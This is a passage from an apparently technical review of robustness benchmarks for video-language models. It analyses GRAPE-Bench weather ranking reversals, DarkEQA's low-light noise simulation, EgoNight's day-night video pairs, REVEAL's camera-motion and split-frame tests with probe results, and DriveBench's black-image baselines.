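These scores also do not measure how much the weather reduced accuracy, because nobody filmed the same events in clear conditions. The 23 models tested on both sets averaged 72.1% on the real set, 71.8% on the clean crash videos and 63.5% on the crash videos with simulated weather. The similar averages on the real set and the clean videos more likely mean that the real questions were easier, or that annotators kept only those that a person could answer, than that real weather does no harm.

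### The ranking reversals

MiniCPM-V 4.5 was more accurate than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a model of about the same size, in all four simulated driving conditions but less accurate in all four real ones. Among the larger models, Google's Gemma 4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B each showed the same pattern when compared with Cosmos-Reason2-32B.

The table shows each model's lead over the Cosmos model of similar size, in percentage points. A minus sign means Cosmos was ahead. The paper does not report the clean figures in this form, but adding each model's published drop to its perturbed accuracy gives them.

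| Condition | MiniCPM over Cosmos-8B: clean | Simulated | Real | Gemma over Cosmos-32B: clean | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +1.6 | +3.5 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +5.6 | −7.4 |
| Snow | +3.2 | +3.7 | −4.3 | +2.3 | +3.4 | −5.2 |
| Night | +1.1 | +2.2 | −5.0 | +3.9 | +6.9 | −7.0 |
| Fog | +1.5 | +0.5 | −12.0 | +3.3 | +7.0 | −5.3 |

The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Cosmos-8B beat MiniCPM by 6.8 points on the whole real set. If exactly one of the two models was right on a quarter of the questions, the margin of error on that gap is about 2.4 points, or somewhat more after accounting for shared clips. Some of the individual results are much weaker evidence. MiniCPM's half-point lead in simulated fog is too small to be meaningful, and the 4.3-point gap in real snow is within the margin of error for 327 questions.

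In the clean columns of the table, MiniCPM and Gemma were already ahead on the crash videos. Simulated weather increased MiniCPM's average lead only from 1.9 points to 2.5, and Gemma's more substantially, from 3.1 to 5.7. The reversal therefore appears even when clean crash videos are compared with real bad weather, with no simulation involved.

The full ranking also changed more with real weather than with simulated weather. The 23 models tested on both sets form 253 pairs. Adding simulated weather to the crash videos changed which model was ahead in about 11 of those pairs. Moving from simulated to real weather changed it in about 39, and moving from the clean crash videos to real weather changed it in about 38.

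Model rankings on simulated weather and on the clean crash videos each have a rank correlation of 0.87 with rankings on the real-weather set. Both correlations are high, so the rankings mostly agree and the reversals that He and colleagues describe are exceptions. But for choosing among these models for use in real rain, accuracy on clean video would have been about as useful as accuracy on simulated weather.

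Simulated weather can reorder models more than this. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 models that plan a car's path, first on clean input and then under nine perturbations. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models, and one model, AutoVLA, fell from sixth to last. The test scored driving plans rather than answers to questions, and it included no real snow, so it cannot show whether the ranking in simulated snow was closer than the clean ranking to the one real snow would produce.

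### What could explain the reversals

He et al. are more cautious in their discussion than in their headline finding. They note that the two sets contain different scenes and questions, and attribute the reversals to a broad shift between the sets. Answering questions about crashes with pedestrians may take different skills from answering questions about ordinary drives, whatever the weather.

The models also received different inputs. The Cosmos models received two frames per second, up to 768 frames, while MiniCPM and Gemma received at most 32 frames in total. The frame counts are nearly equal for a 15-second clip, but a 30-second clip would give Cosmos 60 frames. At 60 frames, Cosmos could also receive roughly 420,000 pixels per frame, about twice what MiniCPM received. If the crash videos, which came from the web, were less sharp than the real driving clips, the extra detail would have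 helped Cosmos mainly on the real set.

Studies of clear video suggest that resolution, frame rate and frame sampling usually have small effects on overall scores. *Video-Index* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on dozens of benchmarks and found a median gain of 3.0 points from higher resolution and 2.1 from a higher frame rate. *Meta-Video* also found that resolution made little difference. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two samplers whose frames were offset by half a step. The samplers led to different answers on 23.6% of questions, but total accuracy differed by less than a point. In contrast, MiniCPM's score relative to Cosmos shifted by about 9 points between the simulated and real sets. Fine detail may matter more in fog than in clear air, but it would have to matter much more to explain a shift of that size.

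Comparing Qwen3-VL-8B with Cosmos-Reason2-8B on GRAPE-Bench gives stronger evidence. NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason2-8B by training Qwen3-VL-8B further, so they share an architecture, and He and colleagues used the same frame sampling for both. Qwen3-VL-8B led by 3.0 points on average in simulated weather but trailed by 4.3 on the real set, and the order reversed in all four conditions. It also led by 3.4 points on the clean crash videos. The reversal must therefore come from what NVIDIA's training changed, not from input format.

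That training included driving footage. The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 8B* lists an autonomous-vehicle dataset among the March 2026 additions. The card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 32B* reports that the model scored 70.2% on self-driving tests, compared with 48.1% for the Qwen model it was built from. Familiarity with ordinary driving footage would explain why Cosmos did well on the real set, but not why it did worse than Qwen on crashes, especially since NVIDIA also reports that the 8B model's score on a collision test rose from 34% to 74%. The style of the questions may be part of the reason.

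Real weather could still be part of the explanation. NVIDIA's driving data may include rain and snow, and the model may have learned to handle them in a way that does not help with simulated rain. The published results cannot separate this effect from general familiarity with roads. He and colleagues report that fine-tuning another model on the synthetic set raised its accuracy on the real one, but that result is ambiguous in the same way.

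Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would take clear-weather clips from the same driving collections, have the same annotators write questions about them, and test each model on the original clips and on copies with simulated rain. If Cosmos already led on the original clips, the reversal would be due to the footage and questions. If it led only in real rain, the simulation would be missing something that affects how the models rank.

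## Night scenes: DarkEQA and EgoNight

Darkness is easier to study on its own than fog or rain, because a researcher can dim a picture by an exact amount or film the same place again after sunset. *DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) dims pictures by exact amounts. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind MLVP) uses footage of the same places by day and by night, along with computer-generated scenes. GRAPE-Bench and PVRBench also darken footage, but at only one strength each, so neither shows how performance declines as the light fades.

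DarkEQA (titled *DarkQA* in a later version) tests models on single images, not video. A person recorded a route through each of 52 scanned indoor scenes, and software rendered views along it at fixed intervals. The model receives one view and one question with a short list of possible answers. The dataset has 3,911 views and about 9,400 questions, which cover the type of room, whether it suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether an object is present, what colour an object is, and which object is closest. Software computes the answers from the scans' labels and depth, and no language model wrote the questions.

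### Simulating the sensor

Dimming a finished picture leaves it too clean, because the noise is dimmed along with the scene. To add the grain of real low light, Park and colleagues work back to the values that a sensor would have recorded:

1. The software undoes the camera's processing, including its brightness curve, colour correction and white balance. It then keeps only one colour per pixel (red, green or blue), because that is all a sensor records.
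2. It divides the light by a random factor between 100 and 300, draws a random photon count for each pixel, and multiplies the result back up by the same factor.
3. It adds the errors of the electronics: readout noise with a slight colour cast, offsets that show as horizontal bands, and rounding.
4. It repeats the camera's processing, filling in each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours.
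5. During this processing it dims the picture to the chosen level, then applies the brightness curve and rounds to 256 values.

If the light falls by a factor of 200, a pixel that collected 10,000 photons collects 50, and the random variation rises from 1% to 14% of the signal. Multiplying the signal restores the brightness but leaves the variation at 14%. Step 4 then spreads each error to neighbouring pixels, which turns fine grain into coloured blotches.

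Park and colleagues also made a noise-free copy of each dark image by multiplying the linear light by a factor *k*. With a pure power curve, this comes to the same thing as multiplying the finished pixel by a constant:

(*k* · *V*^2.2)^(1/2.2) = *k*^(1/2.2) · *V*

At the darkest level, *k* is 1/512 and pixel values are multiplied by about 0.06. White falls from 255 to 15, which leaves 16 possible brightness values in the picture. Comparing the dimmed copy with the one that also has noise shows how much harm the noise adds.

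However, the amount of noise does not match the brightness. The paper describes the noise as level-dependent but gives the same settings for every level. At the mildest level, an image keeps a quarter of its light but has the noise of a scene 100 to 300 times darker than the original.

### Accuracy by darkness level

The table gives mean accuracy, calculated from the published results, for six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. "Brightened" means that DarkIR, a neural network that restores dark photographs, processed the image before the model received it.

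| Level | Light left | Dimmed | Dimmed, then brightened | Dimmed with noise | Dimmed with noise, then brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All | 73.0% | – | – | – |
| L1 | 1/4 | 72.7% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| L2 | 1/16 | 72.0% | 71.7% | 65.4% | 57.4% |
| L3 | 1/64 | 69.0% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 53.9% |
| L4 | 1/181 | 62.7% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 58.7% |
| L5 | 1/512 | 47.8% | 68.9% | 37.4% | 61.5% |

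Without noise, the models lost only one point when the light fell to 1/16 of its original level, and most of the loss came below 1/64. With noise, they lost another 6 to 11 points at every level. At L1, which removes three quarters of the light, noise caused nearly the whole loss. But the noise at that level is too strong for the brightness, so the L1 figure overstates the harm of losing that much light.

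Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o only with noise, and its score fell from 74.8% to 59.3% at L5. The six open models lost between 27 and 42 points. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-VL's 8B and 32B versions both scored about 74% on the original images, but with noise at L5 the 8B version scored 42.8% and the 32B version 31.5%.

At L5, some models scored lower than GPT-4 did when given only the question text. On questions about colour, accuracy fell below that text-only score at both L4 and L5. The dark images may have misled these models, although a fairer baseline would be each model's own score without the image.

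DarkEQA pairs each question with one image, so it may overstate the effect of noise on video, where a model could in principle average out some of the grain across several frames.

### Brightening the image first

Brightening worked very well on the noise-free images, recovering 21 of the 25 points lost at L5. DarkIR may fill in some detail from its training, but its only information about a particular room comes from the image, so most of the evidence must have survived in those 16 brightness values. Most of the questions therefore remained answerable, and the models' poor accuracy on the unbrightened images was mostly a failure to use that evidence.

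On noisy images, brightening raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1, L2 and L3. Accuracy was higher on brightened L5 images (61.5%) than on brightened L3 images (53.9%), even though the L5 images were darker and had no more detail to recover. The low accuracy at L3 must therefore be largely due to the enhancer. Park and colleagues suggest that such enhancers may be biased towards certain levels of darkness.

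A system could brighten only very dark images. If it had brightened only those at L4 and L5, mean accuracy with noise would never have fallen below 58.7%. The right threshold would probably differ for another enhancer, and Park and colleagues tested only this one.

### EgoNight's day and night pairs

EgoNight uses video from the viewpoint of a person walking around. It has 90 night videos and 3,658 questions from three sources:

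| Part | Night videos | Questions | Source | Matching day video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 2,029 | Rendered indoor scenes | Exact |
| Sofia | 20 | 813 | Filmed in homes, shops, offices and streets in Sofia, Bulgaria | Approximate |
| Oxford | 20 | 816 | Filmed outdoors in Oxford | None |

For the rendered pairs, a person steered a virtual camera through each scene at walking speed. The software replayed the same path with different lighting, so every object is in the same place in both versions. The night versions use household lamps in 30 scenes and a spotlight that imitates a torch in 20.

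For the filmed pairs, the wearer first recorded a walk by day with a camera fixed to the forehead. At night the same person played the daytime video on a phone and copied its pace, viewpoints and actions, such as locking a door or putting down keys. Zhang and colleagues then trimmed the two recordings to match. Each pair took two to three hours to produce. The Oxford clips come from a dataset that Wang, Bian and colleagues recorded with Meta's Aria glasses for research on 3D vision (*Seeing in the Dark*, 2025).

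Eight of the 12 question types are paired, meaning the same question and answer apply by day and by night. The other four, such as identifying a light source, apply only at night. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers. GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions and was one of the ten models tested. People agreed with its marking in 95.7% of 300 sampled cases, so the marking itself seems reliable.

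### The day-night gap by question type

At night, GPT-4.1 averaged only 30.9% over the three parts, and the best open model, InternVL3-8B, averaged 20.1%. The paper reports declines from day to night of 32.8% on the rendered pairs and 25.0% on the filmed ones, but its text does not state whether these are relative drops or percentage points. The ten models averaged about 17% on the rendered night videos, which would imply a daytime score of about 26% if the decline is relative and 50% if it is in percentage points.

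The paper gives daytime scores by question type only in a chart, but it describes which types fell more at night. The table shows that description next to the mean night scores.

| Question type | Rendered, night | Filmed in Sofia, night | Drop from day to night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 13.4% | 14.0% | Larger |
| Reading text | 24.5% | 16.3% | Larger |
| Order of places visited | 20.2% | 18.5% | Larger |
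| Finding the way | 12.1% | 18.5% | Smaller |
| Counting fixed objects | 15.8% | 19.1% | Smaller |
| Spotting oddities, such as a door merged with a wall | 16.4% | – | Smaller |
| Spatial relations | 23.2% | 27.3% | Not described |
| Actions | – | 17.5% | Not described |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions suffer less because models can draw on context and the order of events. A simpler explanation, as with GRAPE-Bench's hardest questions, is that models were less accurate on them to begin with and so had less to lose. That probably explains part of the pattern, but not the drop in object recognition. According to the paper, object recognition was among the easier types by day, but at night it scored below counting in both sets, so its accuracy fell further than counting's in both absolute and relative terms.

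The way the questions were written probably widens the gap. The prompts for all eight paired types asked GPT-4.1 for questions that would be harder to answer in low light, so the gap does not describe an average question about these scenes. The draft answers to these questions also came from the day video, where more is visible.

In one example, the question is how much the milk costs. The daytime footage shows a price of 4.20 leva, but at night the tag is too small and too poorly lit to read. The model replied that it could not tell, which the marking instructions count as wrong. Annotators checked that each question suited both videos, but they had watched the day version first, so they could not judge what someone who saw only the night version would be able to make out. Without a human score on the night videos alone, nobody can tell whether a model made an error or the video lacked the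 evidence.

The strongest models scored higher on the Oxford questions, which GPT-4.1 and the annotators had to base on night footage, than on the Sofia questions. GPT-4.1 scored 39.0% on Oxford and 31.1% on Sofia, even though Zhang and colleagues judge Oxford's lighting to be more difficult. They conclude that people struggle to write challenging questions without a day video. Another possible reason is that fewer of the Oxford questions depend on details hidden by the dark.

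### Exact control and real nights

DarkEQA can measure how much accuracy falls for a given loss of light, because nothing else in the image changes. It can also separate the effect of dimming from that of noise, which is impossible with real night footage. But it dims the whole picture evenly, so it cannot imitate a room lit by a single lamp.

EgoNight's rendered night scenes vary in more than lighting. The easy scenes are moderately dark, the medium ones are darker and grainier, and the hard ones add motion blur. Mean accuracy was 18.5% on easy scenes, 15.9% on medium and 13.0% on hard. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the added effects and describe the scenes and questions as the same at all three levels. However, the published percentages fit groups of 1,430, 387 and 212 questions, which add up to the 2,029 in the synthetic part. The levels therefore seem to contain different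 questions, which may explain some of the decline.

The filmed pairs include street lamps, torches, candles, glare and the camera's own response to the dark. In low light, a camera with automatic settings keeps the shutter open longer, which adds blur, and amplifies the signal, which adds grain, so the picture may be fairly bright but noisy. DarkEQA's L1 and L2 images with noise, where the grain is too strong for the brightness, may resemble such a picture more than its nearly black L5 images do. If so, the expected loss from an ordinary camera in a dim room is closer to 6 or 8 points than to 36. DarkEQA contains no real photographs to check this against.

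Because the Sofia videos are real recordings, nobody knows how much darker each one is, and small differences in the wearer's path or timing remain. The 25.0% gap is therefore an estimate for those 20 walks and those cameras, and it cannot be converted into a loss per unit of light.

EgoNight also offers some evidence that rendered nights resemble filmed ones. Across the ten models, accuracy on the rendered night videos correlated with accuracy on the Sofia videos (0.94) and the Oxford videos (0.86). But these correlations could reflect differences in the models' general skill. That seems to have happened in GRAPE-Bench, where accuracy on clean inputs predicted the models' ranking in real weather as well as accuracy on simulated inputs did. EgoNight's rendered day videos would allow the same check, by showing whether daytime accuracy predicts accuracy on the filmed night videos equally well.

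Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rendered night videos alone raised its accuracy on filmed ones from 14.8% to 20.6%. In a separate experiment that trained on both kinds of video, updating only the language model raised accuracy on filmed videos from 16.4% to 22.3%, while updating only the vision encoder raised it to 20.9%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how EgoNight's answers are usually worded, which would help just as much with daytime videos.

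## REVEAL: whether models register camera motion and combine partly hidden frames

PVRBench's reasoning scores could not show whether a model had failed to perceive a video or had reasoned badly about it. REVEAL, a benchmark that first appeared in February 2026, is another attempt to separate failures to register information from failures to use it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests on up to 12 models. Later versions of the paper also examine where inside a model the information is lost.

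The two most relevant tests in REVEAL check whether a model can tell how the camera moved and whether it can combine several partly hidden frames into one scene. Of the other three, one reverses, cuts or shuffles videos to see whether the model describes the usual order of events instead of the order shown. Another pairs a video with a confident false statement to see whether the model agrees. The last uses blank, reordered or unrelated videos to see whether the model answers from the question's wording alone.

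### Naming the camera's movement

For the main camera test, software makes six eight-second clips from a computer-generated still scene: pan left, pan right, tilt up, tilt down, zoom in and zoom out. To simulate a pan, it places two copies of the picture side by side and slides a window across them. For a tilt, it stacks the copies, and for a zoom, it gradually changes the size of a central crop. The model picks the movement from six options, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

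People named the movement correctly in 98% of 50 clips. The eight models scored between 13.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The published percentages are consistent with a set of 300 clips, 50 for each movement. Guessing on 300 questions would average 16.7% and usually give between 12% and 21%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B scored above that range, and Qwen3-VL-235B did so barely, at 21.3%. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret the scores below 16.7% as a bias against the right answer, but chance could easily explain gaps of three points or less.

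Larger movements and longer clips did not help the models. On more than 200 further clips, which zoomed by up to threefold and lasted up to 15 seconds, the strongest models scored only 15% to 20%. Generating clips more realistically, by placing objects at different depths and moving a virtual camera, raised scores by only about two points.

The published method for simulating tilts may contain an error. For "tilt up", it slides the window down the stacked picture, which is what a camera tilting down would record. People scored 100% on both tilts, so the clips were probably labelled correctly. If the labels were wrong, an accurate model would have lost a third of the marks.

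The other 200 questions ask whether a car changes lanes in a clip filmed from inside it. People answered all 50 sampled questions correctly. Sethuraman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it detected only 24 of 118 lane changes. Its overall accuracy implies that it also reported a lane change in about 11 of the 82 clips that had none. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported a lane change in 15% of the clips that had one and about 17% of those that did not. The models mostly answered that the car stayed in its lane, whether or not it did.

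Newer models have improved at recognizing camera motion, at least with special training. *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models still confused left with right, rotation with a change of position, and moving objects with a moving camera. The paper's fine-tuned 8B model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10% on real videos and 11% on synthetic ones, but remained well below people. *When Left Is Right?* (2026) introduced CameraVLM, a 9B model whose average score on three other camera-motion tests was higher than GPT-6 Astra's and the human average. REVEAL's near-chance scores therefore come from an older group of models and do not show a permanent limit.

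### Naming the movement and coping with it

Reporting how the camera moved is a different ability from answering other questions correctly despite the motion. If a hand-held camera shakes while filming a parked car, a model can identify the car's colour from any sharp frame without detecting the shake. Another model might detect the shake but be unable to read the number plate through the blur.

REVEAL tests only whether models can name the camera movement, and its movements are smooth, with no simulated shake or blur. Results from PVRBench suggest that a model can fail at this and still answer many other questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did no better than guessing on REVEAL's camera clips but scored 44% under PVRBench's simulated camera motion, though some of that may be guesswork.

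The two abilities are more closely connected when a question is about motion or layout. If a pedestrian moves left in the picture, either the pedestrian walked left or the camera turned right. A model that does not register the camera's movement can only use context to tell which happened. REVEAL therefore gives reason to expect errors on many of the drone questions in PVRBench. But drones also move in clean video, so these errors would lower clean accuracy too and not necessarily make the drop larger.

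*CaMo* (2026) trains models on descriptions that combine the camera's movement with the scene's content, to improve their spatial understanding. This assumes that recognizing camera movement and understanding space are linked. One could test this directly by asking a model about both in the same clips, then checking whether it makes more spatial errors on clips where it misreports the movement.

### Scenes split across frames

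Unlike PVRBench's occlusion clips, REVEAL's occlusion test keeps nearly all of the evidence but never shows it all in a single frame. A model can answer only if it combines several frames, or if one fragment happens to be enough.

The test uses 358 videos from NExT-QA with 379 multiple-choice questions, 196 on temporal reasoning and 183 on spatial reasoning. Software divides each frame into 128 vertical strips and replaces the frame with four masked copies. Each copy shows up to 24 strips, or 19% of the picture, on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, and all of them appear within six masked frames. When the video plays, a viewer's eye blends the flickering strips into a whole picture.

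The table gives accuracy on the temporal questions with and without "Cannot determine from the video" as an answer option.

| | Must answer: original | Must answer: masked | May decline: original | May decline: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 40% | 74% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 31% | 57% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44% | 6% | 45% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 6% | 54% | 6% |
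| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43% | 2% | 43% | 3% |

The spatial questions gave a similar pattern, with somewhat higher masked scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro (51% and 16%) and GPT-5-nano (49% and 31%).

Sethuraman and colleagues emphasise the results where models could decline to answer. These make Gemini 2.5 Pro look much worse than the results where it had to answer, in which it kept half of its accuracy. The paper reports no score without the video, so some of those correct answers may come from the wording of the questions.

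The three open models' scores are too low to measure how well they combine frames. Guessing among NExT-QA's five options should give about 20%. Scores of 2% to 6% suggest that these models often refused to answer or replied in a form the marking did not accept.

Frame sampling also affects the open models, which received 64 frames per video. A 40-second clip at 30 frames per second becomes 4,800 masked frames, so sampling 64 evenly takes every 75th frame. Because the masks repeat every six frames, those 64 frames would show only two of the six sets of strips, or 48 of the 128 strips. With other clip lengths, all the strips may appear, but they would come from moments more than half a second apart, so the parts of a moving person would not fit together.

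Gemini 2.5 Pro received 24 frames per second, so its input should include every strip within about a quarter of a second if the masked clip keeps its original length. Its drop from 80% to 40% is therefore better evidence of a real difficulty than the open models' scores.

People watched the whole flickering video, so their 92% accuracy does not show that 64 still frames contain enough evidence. Their accuracy also depended on how the strips were arranged, and was only 20% on 25 videos with horizontal instead of vertical strips, although the paper describes people as nearly perfect in all the arrangements tested.

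A smaller experiment avoids most of the sampling problem. Sethuraman and colleagues cut still images into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. Answering the questions required seeing more than one quarter, for example to read a word that ran across the middle.

| | One quarter per frame | All four in a grid |
|---|---|---|
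| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

This is good evidence that models use the same fragments much better when they appear in one image. But Sethuraman and colleagues also conclude that unfamiliar-looking input cannot explain the gap, because it would harm both versions. That holds only if the grid looks as unfamiliar as the separate frames. If the quarters keep their original places, the grid is an ordinary picture, and it is unclear from the description whether they do.

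Real obstructions also sometimes spread the evidence across frames, for example when a car's camera films through a fence or moving windscreen wipers. The earlier example of a parked car behind changing patches assumed that a model could combine partial views of the car from several frames. REVEAL suggests that the models it tested would do this poorly.

### Never encoded, or encoded and then overridden

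The later versions of the paper divide the failures into two kinds. In an encoding failure, the vision encoder never reliably represents the relevant information or never connects it across frames. In an override, the encoder represents it, but the model's expectations or the user's words then outweigh it. Sethuraman and colleagues classify failures on the camera motion and split scene tests as encoding failures, and failures on the other three tests as overrides.

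Sethuraman and colleagues draw part of their evidence from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. If a probe can tell a left pan from a right pan, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form. The researchers trained probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some classified 1,600 clips by which of four camera movements they showed, and others classified 1,300 videos and their reversed copies as playing forwards or backwards.

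| Stage | Camera movement (guessing: 25%) | Forwards or backwards (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 39.3% | 73.1% |
| Projector, which connects it to the language model | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 36.1% | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 34.2% | 53.0% |

The probe can read the direction of playback from the encoder, but this signal almost disappears between layers 9 and 18. Camera movement is hard to read at every stage. This fits the proposed distinction, but the claim that camera movement was never present is too strong. The probe's 39.3% accuracy on camera movement, measured on 320 test clips, is about six standard errors above guessing. At layer 26, the probe still does clearly better than chance on camera movement, but no longer on the direction of playback.

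The encoder probe could also miss information that the encoder's output contains. Before training the probe, Sethuraman and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole picture at each moment. In a simulated pan, whatever leaves one side of the frame reappears on the other, so the average changes very little in either direction. This cannot fully explain the probe's result, because a probe that could not tell left from right but made no other mistakes would still score about 75%. A probe that kept the position of each vector would be a fairer test.

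*Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) supports the weaker version of the claim. It separately probed a Qwen2.5-VL encoder and also found only weak signs of camera motion, especially in the deeper layers.

The evidence for an override has a different weakness. The language-model probes read the last visual token, which the model processes before the question. Later tokens can still draw on other visual tokens and earlier layers. A loss at the last visual token therefore shows that the information has become harder to read there, but it does not show that an expectation has replaced it.

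For split scenes, Sethuraman and colleagues inspected the encoder and found that it merges neighbouring frames in pairs, treats both frames in a pair almost identically, and passes no information between pairs. They then split a diagram of points and connecting lines across frames. The model missed the connection that crossed from one pair to the next, even when they made the line ten times thicker.

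However, the same model could trace a line between separate regions of one frame pair. The encoder mostly keeps those regions apart too, so the language model must have connected them. The language model also receives the fragments from both frame pairs, so it could in principle learn to connect them across time. The experiment shows that the encoder does not make this connection, but it does not rule out fixing the failure by changing the language model.

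For the other tests, the paper measures how much attention the model gives to the video and how its output changes when the video is replaced with noise. The replacement substantially changed the probabilities for the first output token when the question was neutral, but changed them very little when the question was leading. This intervention shows only that the video had little influence on that first token when the question was leading. To locate an override, researchers would need to restore or block visual information at particular layers and see whether the answer changes, which Sethuraman and colleagues leave to future work.

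All of these internal measurements come from the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models. Researchers outside Google and OpenAI cannot inspect Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5-nano this way, so the same wrong answers from those models may have other causes.

### What each failure would mean for a remedy

If the encoder does not represent camera motion, the language model needs better information about movement, either from a retrained encoder or from separate software. Prompting it to watch more carefully will not help. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* uses a separate 3D model to estimate the movement and adds the result to the prompt, which improved recognition without retraining the video-language model. *When Left Is Right?* argues that geometric information alone is not enough, and also trains the language model to interpret it.

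When a scene is split across frames, software could combine them before the model receives them. With REVEAL's black masks, keeping the brightest value of each pixel over six successive frames would nearly restore the picture. Real obstructions are harder to remove because the software must identify which pixels belong to the obstruction while the scene behind it moves.

If the model has the visual information but overrides it, a sharper picture would help little, and the changes need to come after the encoder. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest training that does not reward agreement with the user, or giving visual tokens more weight in the late layers, but they tested neither.

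REVEAL does not show whether models fail in fog or darkness because the encoder loses the evidence or because the language model does not use it. To find out, researchers could train a probe to read a simple fact, such as the colour of a traffic light, from the encoder's output on clean and foggy clips, and then test it on new foggy ones. If the probe succeeded where the model answered wrongly, the encoder would have kept the evidence, and retraining the language model might be enough. If the probe failed but people could still see the colour, it would probably make more sense to start by improving the encoder.

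## Still-image tests: answers without the picture, and the effect of severity

A small drop in accuracy may mean only that a model makes little use of the picture. REVEAL checks for this with blank and unrelated videos, but PVRBench and GRAPE-Bench report no scores without the video. They also apply each perturbation at only one strength, so they don't show how accuracy changes as conditions get worse. Studies of still images have tested models without the picture and with the same perturbation at several strengths.

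### Driving questions with a black image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs based on DriveLM, an earlier collection of street scenes. The questions cover how an object is moving (perception), what it will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car itself will steer and change speed (behaviour). The researchers tested twelve models on the clean images, on copies with 15 kinds of perturbation, and on completely black images. The perturbations include darkness, fog, rain, snow, water on the lens and motion blur.

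In DriveLM, "going straight" was the right answer to about 79% of the behaviour questions, so a model could score well by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers. They also removed questions that depend on several frames and favoured ones that GPT-4o answered correctly, taking a correct answer as a sign that the image held enough evidence. But GPT-4o may have guessed some of those answers, in which case some of the questions kept can be answered without the image.

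The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions, which have three options, so guessing would score 33%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | −2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | −20.5 |
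| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | −36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | −37.0 |

The first four models had almost the same accuracy with or without the picture. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which fits a set of 200 questions, so the differences for these models are five answers or fewer. The wording of the questions helps explain this, because it names the camera and gives the object's coordinates in the image, from which a model can guess which way a car is probably heading. Xie and colleagues found signs of such guessing in Qwen2-VL 7B's text-only answers.

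Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored well below chance when given a black image, probably because they often declined to answer, which counts as wrong. They might have guessed many of the answers correctly if the test had forced them to choose, so their large drops in score are weak evidence that they relied heavily on the picture.

How the picture is removed may also affect whether a model answers. ClueProbe, by Zhang and colleagues, sorts video questions by how much evidence the video contains. In that test, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of answerable questions when the video was blank, but only 5% of unanswerable ones when there was no video. Although the two figures come from different questions, they suggest that a blank video can prompt refusals that a missing one does not. A fair test without the picture should therefore require the model to choose an answer.

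DriveBench's behaviour questions provide much less evidence about whether models use the images. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The same seven models scored only 23% to 37% with clean images, so most of their scores could not fall much before reaching chance.

People's accuracy on the behaviour questions fell from 69.5% to 54.1% on average across the perturbations, so the perturbations had hidden useful evidence. On the same task, GPT-4o's score fell only from 45.4 to 44.3, and it reached 50.0 with black images. A language model gave these scores, which also reflect the quality of the explanation. GPT-4o was apparently less affected than people because it was drawing its answers from something other than the picture.

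Open-ended questions make it even harder to tell whether a model is using the picture. On prediction and planning questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the images were replaced with black ones. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any street, so a judge that rewards plausible answers will give it credit.

### How the missing picture changes the reading of a drop

Suppose a model scores 60% on clean images, 58% in fog and 57% with no image. The clean image adds only 3 points, and fog removes 2 of them. The model still looks very robust if we measure only its absolute drop (2 points) or its relative drop (3%).

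Saxena and colleagues use accuracy without the image as the floor, and on their measure this model loses two thirds of the accuracy that the image added. A second model might score 60% on clean images, 50% in fog and 30% with no image. It loses five times as many points as the first model, but only a third of the accuracy that the image added.

The two-thirds figure is very uncertain. If the test has 1,000 questions, and removing the image changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of them, the 3-point gain has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points. The safest conclusion is that this test barely measures the first model's vision. The model might still interpret images well when a question requires it.

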